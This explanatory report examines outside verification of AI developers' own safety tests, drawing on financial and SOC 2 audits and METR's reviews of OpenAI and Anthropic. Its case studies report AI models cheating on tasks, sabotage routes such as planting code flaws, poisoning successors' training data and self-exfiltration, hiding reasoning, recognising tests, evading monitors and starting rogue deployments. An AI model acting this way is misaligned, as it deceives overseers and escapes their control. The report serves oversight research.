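# Developer-run AI testing with external verification

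## What does it mean to verify a developer's tests instead of repeating them?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They run most of these tests themselves and publish some of the results. Governments, customers and insurers who need to rely on the results can trust the company or arrange their own tests. Developer-run testing with external verification is a middle option. The company still tests its own models, but an outside verifier checks how it tested, repeats selected tests and reports on whether the company's account of the results is accurate. Auditors have checked companies' financial accounts in much the same way since the 19th century.

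Take a developer that reports that its newest model falls just short of the level at which its own policy would class the model as dangerous. The ability in question is autonomous AI research, meaning the work of an AI researcher done without human help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the large developers' industry body, gives a result of this sort as an example of one that an outsider could usefully re-run. Some invented figures make the case easier to follow. Say the developer gave the model 100 research tasks, drew its danger line at 50 solved tasks, and counted 46. (Real policies seldom boil a danger down to one number.)

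The 100 tasks are an evaluation: a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The line at 50 is a threshold. Developers set thresholds in their safety policies, and when a model crosses one, the developer must add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer reports the result in a system card, a document published with a new model to describe the model's abilities, test results and risks. A reader of the system card learns that the model scored 46, but may not learn whether it was the same model the developer sells, how hard the staff tried to get its best performance, or whether the scoring program rejected correct answers. An outsider has good reason to ask about these details, because four more solved tasks would have required the developer to act.

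### Who runs the tests, and who checks them

In the simplest arrangement, the developer tests its own model and publishes the results, and nobody checks them. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still stays inside the companies. A developer knows its model better than anyone and has the staff and computers to test it, but it also has a stake in the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict of interest in a company that competes on capability, speed and market share while also deciding when its own model is too risky to release. The company's safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early.

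Their clearest evidence comes from aircraft certification. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US regulator had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the plane's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees representing the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. The case shows how commercial pressure can affect honest staff when a company certifies its own work, though it doesn't show that AI developers shade their results.

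Outsiders can instead design and run their own tests, so the developer doesn't control the scoring. But Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days, with a fraction of the developer's computing budget, staff and tools. As of January 2026, most had the same access as an ordinary user. Some faced tight limits on how many questions they could send, or found that the developer had updated the model halfway through, which invalidated the earlier results. An evaluator who lacks the time or skill to bring out a model's full ability will tend to understate the danger. Skilled evaluators are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs expertise matching the development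 team role for role.

In verification, the developer, which has the access and the skill, runs the tests, and an outsider checks them. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or characterizing a model or the organization that operates it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Accountants drew a similar distinction earlier, which appears in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of an international standard for checking company claims other than historical accounts. In an "attestation engagement", somebody else does the measuring and the checker gives a conclusion on the result, as when an outsider checks the developer's 46. In a "direct engagement", the checker also does the measuring, as when an outsider writes 100 new tasks and scores them.

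Much outside work on AI models neither verifies nor repeats the developer's tests. Developers often hire a biologist or a security specialist to help design tests their own staff couldn't write. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation. It may improve the tests a good deal, but the specialist gives no conclusion on the developer's claims. The accountants' standard likewise separates consulting from assurance.

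A developer can combine verification with independent testing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of the four, the nonprofit lab Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) for gaps and possible improvements. Apollo Research, which specializes in deceptive behavior, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's task is verification, while Apollo's is closer to independent testing. The evaluation nonprofit METR did earlier verification work when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic.

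### How a financial audit works

The audit of company accounts is the usual model for verification, and it has four steps.

1. Management prepares the accounts. In the United States the PCAOB's *AS 1000* makes this division of labor explicit: the statements are management's responsibility, and the auditor's responsibility is to express an opinion on them. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, supervises the auditors of listed companies.)
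2. A standard-setter supplies the criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the accounts. Accounting standards settle, for instance, at what moment a sale counts as revenue. The company and its auditor both have to take them as they find them.
3. The auditor gathers evidence. Part of this is testing controls, the company's own safeguards against error and theft, such as a rule that the clerk who approves a payment can't also make it. Where controls work, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions. The auditor then draws a sample of transactions, traces each one to an order, a delivery note and a payment, and asks the bank to confirm the balances.
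4. The auditor gives an opinion. A clean or "unqualified" opinion means that the accounts as a whole present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting standards. An auditor who finds serious errors must depart from that wording and explain why. One who can't get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or resign.

An audit involves three parties, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text calls the responsible party (the company), the practitioner (the auditor) and the intended users (investors, lenders and others who rely on the report). The auditor writes for the users, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to be independent of the company in both fact and appearance. Auditors have not always met this requirement.

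The phrase "in all material respects" limits the auditor's opinion to material misstatements. A misstatement is any difference, including an omission, between what the company reported and what correct use of the criteria would have produced. Auditors look for material misstatements, those large enough that they could reasonably change a user's decision. Many start with a threshold of around 5 percent of pre-tax profit and adjust it for circumstances. A $10,000 error is immaterial for a company that earned $100 million, but it can be material for a small company that earned only $5,000 more than its bank loan requires.

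An audit conclusion also gives one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the accounts present the position fairly. Under PCAOB rules, this is a high but not absolute level of assurance. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves more risk, and the practitioner reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. A hurried reader may confuse the two, but how much a limited-assurance conclusion tells them depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked.

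### Carrying the audit over to AI evaluations

Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to the financial statements, and a developer's safety, security and computing records to internal controls. The table extends the comparison to the remaining steps.

| In a financial audit | In developer-run AI testing | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Management prepares the accounts | The developer runs evaluations and writes the system card | Close |
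| A standard-setter supplies the criteria | The developer's own policy supplies most of them | Weak |
| The auditor tests controls | The verifier tests safeguards, security and the procedures for running evaluations | Fair |
| The auditor samples transactions | The verifier reads a sample of test records and re-runs some tests | Fair |
| Double entries must balance, and banks confirm them | Records of computing use come nearest | Weak |
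| The auditor gives an opinion on the accounts | The verifier gives an opinion on the developer's claim | Close, if the claim is specific |

The concept of materiality also applies well to AI testing. Suppose the verifier finds that the scoring program wrongly rejected five correct answers. If correcting the error raises the model's count from 46 to 51, the model crosses the threshold and the error is highly material. If the count instead rises from 12 to 17, no decision changes. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same logic when it has assessors concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

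The first weak point is the lack of shared criteria. An auditor who disputes a company's revenue can consult accounting standards, but a verifier who doubts that 50 tasks is the right threshold has no comparable reference. Organizations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability and how much risk is acceptable, and Brundage and colleagues note that the conditions for passing or failing a test are often not written down. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers and might be expected to present their testing favorably, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

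A verifier can still check whether a developer followed its own policy, which catches a company that quietly skips a test it promised to run. But this check favors vague policies. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before release. Such a company will pass because the verifier has almost nothing to check. They want audits to judge companies against laws and good industry practice as well, which helps to the extent that laws and practice are specific.

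The other weak point is bookkeeping. A company that sells goods for $1,000 on credit records the sum twice, once as revenue and once as money the customer owes. The two entries must agree, and the customer's own books show the same $1,000 as a debt. A false entry therefore needs a matching false entry, and sometimes an accomplice. Evaluations have no such checks. If the developer ran its 100 tasks five times, counted 46, 48, 51, 53 and 55, and reported only the 46, its figures would still add up and no customer or bank would hold a conflicting record.

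Computing use offers a partial substitute, because every test run consumes processor time. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor might ask a company to reconcile the computing it declares with the computing its logs show. Unexplained hours might mean that the company left some runs unreported, or simply that it lost track of its own activities. But the developer keeps the logs, and they can't show whether the staff who ran a test seriously tried to bring out the model's abilities.

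### Four things a verifier can do

A verifier can review the methods by reading the evaluation's design and asking whether it measures the danger in question. For example, the reviewer would ask whether the 100 tasks resemble AI research or are short programming puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same doubt about "capture the flag" exercises in cybersecurity, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These exercises may test the ability to attack real systems, or only skill at puzzles. A reviewer also checks the reasoning from score to conclusion for gaps, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. This work requires documents and expertise but little computing. It doesn't check how the evaluation was run, so it will miss a fault in the scoring program.

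A verifier can inspect records to check how the developer ran a test. The main record is the run log, which holds the model version, prompts, settings, outputs and scores. From the log, a verifier can recount the 46 successes, read some of the 54 failures to see whether the model or the scoring program was at fault, and compare the model version with the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff to learn whether decisions follow the written policy. These checks cover only what the developer hands over, so a verifier would need other evidence to discover an unreported run.

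Re-running a result means repeating an evaluation the developer has already reported. The verifier needs a near-identical version of the model along with the original prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum admits are often difficult to obtain. The Forum says re-runs tend to reveal errors in the original testing, bias in the scoring, and models whose results shift with slight changes in wording. Re-runs also take time and computing power, so verifiers have reason to repeat only a sample. Brundage and colleagues include re-running a sample in the second of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which are grades of audit. Models don't answer identically each time, so a slightly different second score wouldn't discredit the first. A faithful re-run also keeps every flaw in the test's design, so if the original used the wrong tasks, the re-run will give the wrong answer too.

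Last, a verifier can attest to the process by formally stating whether the developer's claim about its testing is fair when measured against set criteria. Attestation draws on evidence from reviewing methods, inspecting records and re-running results, and adds a signed conclusion that states its level of assurance (reasonable or limited) and its scope (the systems, risks, claims and period covered). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a prototype report template that draws on business accounting, though testing of the template is at an early stage.

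The value of an attestation depends on the wording of the claim. A verifier could attest, perhaps even with reasonable assurance, to the claim "We ran the 100 tasks that our policy names, on the version we released, with the settings we describe, and the model solved 46." Most readers care about the claim "The model can't do AI research on its own," but verifiers don't yet have agreed criteria for judging it.

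## What have outside reviews of AI developers' own tests found?

The nonprofit METR has published at least four reviews of a developer's own testing or reasoning about risk. One covered OpenAI, in 2025, and three covered Anthropic, between October 2025 and May 2026. In all four, METR criticized the methods and reasoning but didn't re-run the developers' evaluations.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss

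In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can't add safeguards or cut off access after such a release. It therefore needed to test the finished model and also find out whether an attacker could make it dangerous through further training.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model. They trained a near-final version of the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it on biology data and hacking exercises to make it as capable as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build such a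 model from scratch. They judged the results against the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

OpenAI invited METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the research team. The results and transcripts they saw came from a trial of the method on o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards, when it already had the reviewers' recommendations.

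OpenAI kept the scope narrow. It would consider only recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, concerned better elicitation or additional tests, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR looked at biology and chemistry and at cybersecurity, two of the three categories in OpenAI's policy. It didn't judge the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It also didn't consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on. The time limit excluded any defect that would take a month to repair, though a company close to a release has an obvious reason to set one.

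METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as high-urgency: seven on elicitation, six on additional evaluations, one on safeguards, and three requests for information. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A later model's result on ProtocolQA could therefore determine whether it counted as High, so an error in the test could easily affect that classification.

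| What METR asked for as high-urgency | What OpenAI did, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Further checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed an earlier version that had overstated performance, and re-ran all models |
| Training data closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Plots of how scores change with more computing at test time, for biology and cybersecurity | Published a plot for one evaluation |
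| Clear assumptions about the attacker's computing, skill and data | Defined them in the paper |
| Figures that separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Clear criteria for classing a model as High | Explained why it uses ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. It was generous about the plots, since it had asked for them in both biology and cybersecurity but found them for only one evaluation. OpenAI wrote that it had added plots for both.

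The two organizations' totals are also hard to reconcile. METR reported that, according to OpenAI's model card, OpenAI had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The model card dated August 5, 2025 gives only a combined count for the three reviewers, with OpenAI acting on 11 of 22 recommendations. The number nine appears there as the count of high-urgency recommendations that OpenAI adopted, out of 12. Neither document lists all 17 of METR's recommendations, so readers can't resolve the discrepancy.

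METR asked OpenAI what would lead it to class a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it did have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Pre-registration means setting a threshold before seeing the score, so outsiders who can't see the threshold can't tell whether the company kept to it.

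Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the biology tests and scored lower on the others. The comparison depends on OpenAI's judgment of o3, which it made without publishing clear criteria. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the final tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High. The outside reviewers had improved the evidence for that decision, but they could not check how OpenAI reached it from that evidence.

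In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explained why it asked outsiders to review its methodology rather than run independent tests. It said the fine-tuning experiments required infrastructure and expertise that few organizations outside the major labs have. Outsiders with fewer resources would probably have learned little about the worst case, so OpenAI thought their time was better spent checking its claims. It hopes to use the same approach wherever access or infrastructure makes outside testing impractical, or where no outside test exists yet.

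This is a strong argument for leaving the training to OpenAI, since an evaluation nonprofit would struggle to match its training software and seven-figure computing budget. It is a weaker argument for leaving the measuring to OpenAI. SecureBio ran its own biology tests on OpenAI's fine-tuned model and got independent scores without repeating the training. Access also differs from infrastructure because the developer decides who gets it. Outsiders should be skeptical if a company limits access and then cites limited access as the reason for an outside review instead of an outside test.

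### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic asked METR to check an argument about risk, whereas OpenAI had asked it to check a set of experiments. The argument was about sabotage, defined as autonomous actions by a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's announcement described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy.

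Anthropic claimed that the sabotage risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine routes to harm, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's computers. To support its conclusion on every route, it argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

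According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on August 20 and covered the draft as it stood on October 26. METR saw the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's earlier tests of Opus 4's behavior, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule that the model fell below the next autonomy threshold in its policy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgment depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.

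One of Anthropic's answers about the model's chain of thought turned out to be wrong. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to omit them from the text while still having them. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. An outsider who could only query the model would have had trouble discovering the mistake, and Anthropic's own staff had missed it until METR asked.

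METR agreed with the overall conclusion and the claim about unreliability, and "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. Its main objection was that Anthropic had argued only about complex tasks, while keeping quiet about a bad goal may be simple, since a model could do so out of habit without any elaborate plan. METR added that a model might recognize a test without writing that it had, which would weaken the behavioral evidence. It also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how difficult it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company. METR thought none of these problems was large enough to change the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

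Anthropic addressed many of the criticisms before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant and nine minor, including some that METR added later. METR also checked the redactions and found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4.

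### Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed in two versions

In February 2026 Anthropic made almost the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. It said the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR received the report on February 11 and sent back a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then published a review of each version. It recommends its review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it, before commenting on it.

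For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal critique and five passages it had redacted from the public version. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections.

One of METR's concerns was that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, its set of tests for bad goals, might not be sensitive enough. Many of the scenarios were artificial, METR expected that the model could recognize this, and Anthropic hadn't studied in depth how that affected the model's behavior. METR also knew of misbehavior that the assessment hadn't caught, so it suspected that there was more. On its own tasks, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in identical ways. Anthropic claimed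 that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment, and METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain".

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

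The revision addressed some of METR's lesser criticisms. Anthropic's February text had treated reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, as the main source of bad goals. METR pointed out that other stages could produce them too. Between the two versions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim about its training practices, but it kept both of its major objections.

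Some of Anthropic's private disclosures made METR more cautious. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments. Anthropic had also scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4 percent of them. A basic human check of the environments it missed largely reassured METR.

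METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about a model that is already out, but a company deciding whether to release a model has no such record.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR returned to the survey in May 2026, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In that section, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research would serve as an early indicator for other fields. Its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so it based the claim mainly on survey answers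 from 16 staff members.

Anthropic had written that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had originally answered otherwise. Three thought improved tooling would likely make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought this was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR repeated in its March review that all five had changed their answers.

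For the May review, METR asked for the underlying material, and Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 negative answers and one missing. In March, METR had worked from Anthropic's published account and repeated the mistake.

The survey had more serious flaws than the count. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 percent. Anthropic had told respondents that it would use the answers to rule the next safety level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Staff who gave alarming answers received follow-up messages that could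 have pressured them to reconsider, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries. METR's own trials with software developers had also made it doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

METR objected to the argument as well as the data. It argued that an AI system that ran every experiment while people chose the direction wouldn't fully automate AI research, but could still speed up progress enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had in mind.

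METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It also relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A financial auditor in that position would have had to withhold an opinion, whereas METR gave both its opinion and its criticism. This tells a careful reader more, but someone who sees only that METR "agreed" will overestimate how convincing METR found Anthropic's evidence.

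METR expected Anthropic to correct the count in the public report and to say that employees had been asked to assume only "modest" tooling improvements, a word the report had left out.

### What METR had to take on trust

In the pilot, part of the case that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over earlier models depended on its effective compute, an estimate of how much computing a model's performance would have required if training methods had stayed the same. Anthropic gave METR its figures and some of the method behind them, but METR couldn't directly verify them. METR also wanted to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic allowed this and issued an open call for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's, but one interview is weak evidence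 for a long list of answers about training, tools and test results.

None of these reviews had an equivalent of the letter an auditor sends to a client's bank to confirm a balance. METR's own measurements gave it some independent evidence about what the models could do, but it depended on Anthropic for facts about how a model had been trained, what staff had observed, and whether anyone had reported a breach of the company's safety policy. The answer on training pressure was corrected because Anthropic's staff looked into the question and reported an awkward finding. A dishonest company could have repeated the word "negligible", and METR would have had little chance of noticing.

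When it announced the pilot, METR said it had assumed good faith behind many of Anthropic's statements, and it warned that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. The terms also favored the developers, since OpenAI had to approve METR's text and Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews.

The errors METR caught were mostly honest mistakes, such as a wrong answer passed between teams, a miscounted response, and a conclusion stronger than its evidence. Such errors are probably common, and a reviewer who finds them is useful. But all three Anthropic reviews ended in agreement that the risk was low. METR has not yet had to tell a developer, in a review of this kind, that its conclusion was wrong, so these cases provide no evidence of how either side would behave with a release at stake.

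### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its Frontier Risk Report, a May 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR set the questions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models in-house. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

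METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a sizable one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR did more than check companies' claims. No company had written a risk report for it to review, so METR assessed the risks itself. In the accountants' terms, this was closer to a direct engagement than to an attestation. METR used four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and set the agents eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. One METR researcher spent some weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's agents. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful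 behavior but varied in quality.

The study also assessed each company's whole operation over a period, whereas the earlier reviews covered particular models. METR thinks this is a much better way to assess the risk from misaligned models, because the most capable systems may be in use inside a company well before the public can use them. It also believes its broader access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far, though it is judging its own work in a report to its supporters.

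METR still relied on the companies for some important facts, including the architecture of their models and their monitoring arrangements. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the models' written reasoning to look legible, and they reported some incidents to METR privately. METR could compare these accounts with its own test results and four companies with one another, which it couldn't do when it reviewed a single developer's report.

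Developers do not always get an outside review when they publish a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. He thought the trust should at least ask for one next time.

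## What does an assurance report on a technology company's controls promise?

METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic followed no set form. METR devised its own scale of agreement and settled the scope with each developer. Accountants who examine technology companies follow written standards that determine the parts of the report, who may sign it and much of its wording.

The best-known American report of this kind is SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced in 2011. It exists because customers can't easily inspect the companies that hold their data. A hospital that stores records with a cloud provider has no practical way to check who can open them, and the provider can't host an inspection team from every customer. So the provider hires one accounting firm to examine its controls and shares the firm's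 report with customers.

### The parts of a SOC 2 report

The company's managers write a large part of the report themselves. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can attest to the controls. A full report has four parts:

1. In the system description, management sets out the service, the software and people behind it, and the controls.
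2. In the assertion, management states that the description is fair and that the controls suit their purpose. In some reports it also states that the controls worked.
3. In the opinion, the accounting firm gives its own conclusion on the same points.
4. In the tests and results, the firm lists what it checked and what it found, including exceptions, which are cases where a control didn't work as described.

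A report can combine a clean opinion with several exceptions, so a customer who reads only the opinion will miss them. For example, if an employee kept system access for a week after resigning, the auditor asks how often this happened and whether another control limited the damage, then decides whether the company still met the criterion.

A speaker in the Journal of Accountancy podcast episode *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) equates the level of assurance in a SOC 2 report with that of a financial statement audit, which is reasonable assurance. But a SOC 2 report isn't a certificate, and the accountants who perform these examinations don't call the result "compliance."

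Some companies misunderstand even the basic format of a SOC 2 report. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance*, by the accounting firm Linford & Co, describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" with a system description, a list of controls and a management assertion, but no auditor's opinion. Linford tells customers to look for the signed opinion first.

The full report goes only to readers who know enough about the service to interpret it, such as customers and regulators. (A shorter public version, SOC 3, leaves out the detail.)

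### How much the company chooses

The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Security is the only mandatory category, according to the compliance vendor Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, and a company adds any of the other four based on the services it sells.

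The company also chooses the boundary of the system. The AICPA allows an examination to cover a whole organization, one division, one function or one type of information. A company that sells three products can commission a report on one of them. Financial accounting gives managers much less freedom. A listed company can't leave a loss-making division out of its accounts and still get a clean opinion.

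Within the boundary, management picks the controls, since the criteria describe only the outcomes those controls must achieve. One criterion, for example, requires a company to test and approve changes to its systems before putting them into use. A bank's software supplier might meet it with a formal committee, and a start-up with a rule that a second engineer approves each change. The auditor can reject a control that is too weak for the criterion, but doesn't assess whether a different boundary would have been more useful to the reader.

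### One control under two types of report

There are two types of SOC 2 report (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, whose model solved 46 of 100 research tasks where 50 was the danger line, wants a report on its evaluation team. It draws the report's boundary around the platform where the team runs its tests and lists this control under the criterion on changes: "Every dangerous-capability test is logged and reviewed before release." The figures below are also invented.

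| | Type 1, as of March 1 | Type 2, January 1 to June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor does | Reads the procedure and follows one test through the platform to see that a release can't proceed without a reviewer's approval | Obtains a list of the 60 tests in the period, picks 15, and looks for a log and an approval dated before release |
| What the auditor finds | The design would achieve the aim if staff followed it | 14 tests in order, and one approval signed two days after release |
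| What the auditor reports | A clean opinion on the design | One exception, and a clean opinion if another control covered the gap |

The Type 2 report is much more useful because the auditor has seen staff follow the rule in 14 cases and break it in one. A developer could get the Type 1 report in March and stop using the control in April.

Suppose the test with 46 successes is one of the 14 in order, but its scoring program wrongly rejected five correct answers, so the true count was 51. The reviewer saw a number below 50 in the log and approved the release. The auditor finds a complete log and an approval with the right date, so the report lists no exception for this test, even though the model crossed the developer's danger line.

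The auditor made no mistake, because the control required a review and one took place. A stricter control might have required the reviewer to read 20 failed attempts and record whether the model or the scoring program caused each failure. The auditor would then have asked for those records, and there would have been a fair chance of finding the error. But management writes the control, and a stricter one creates more opportunities for exceptions.

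The auditor also picks the 15 tests from a list that the developer supplies, which may leave out tests that staff ran outside the platform. The opinion does not cover anything after June 30, and a six-month report goes out of date faster for an AI system than for a payroll system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

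### Reports that all look the same

The example assumes that the auditor reads the procedure and opens the logs. In 2026, that assumption came into question for part of the SOC 2 market.

Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that automatically collect the evidence for an examination. Some advertise a finished report within weeks or even hours. Most vendors aren't accounting firms, so they refer their customers to firms, often small ones, that can sign the report. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five such reports would be identical apart from the client's logo. The magazine also cautioned that a rushed examiner may take the client's word on matters that call for a test. O'Brien and the other critics it interviewed have a commercial reason to complain, because they work for established firms that lose business to cheaper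 rivals.

The AICPA has nevertheless acted on the complaint. Accounting firms in the United States examine one another's work through peer review, and in May 2026 the AICPA issued an alert to the reviewers. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm breaks professional standards if it uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients instead of responding to each client's risks. The AICPA told reviewers that reading one file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five engagements by different partners, which a customer with a single report can't do.

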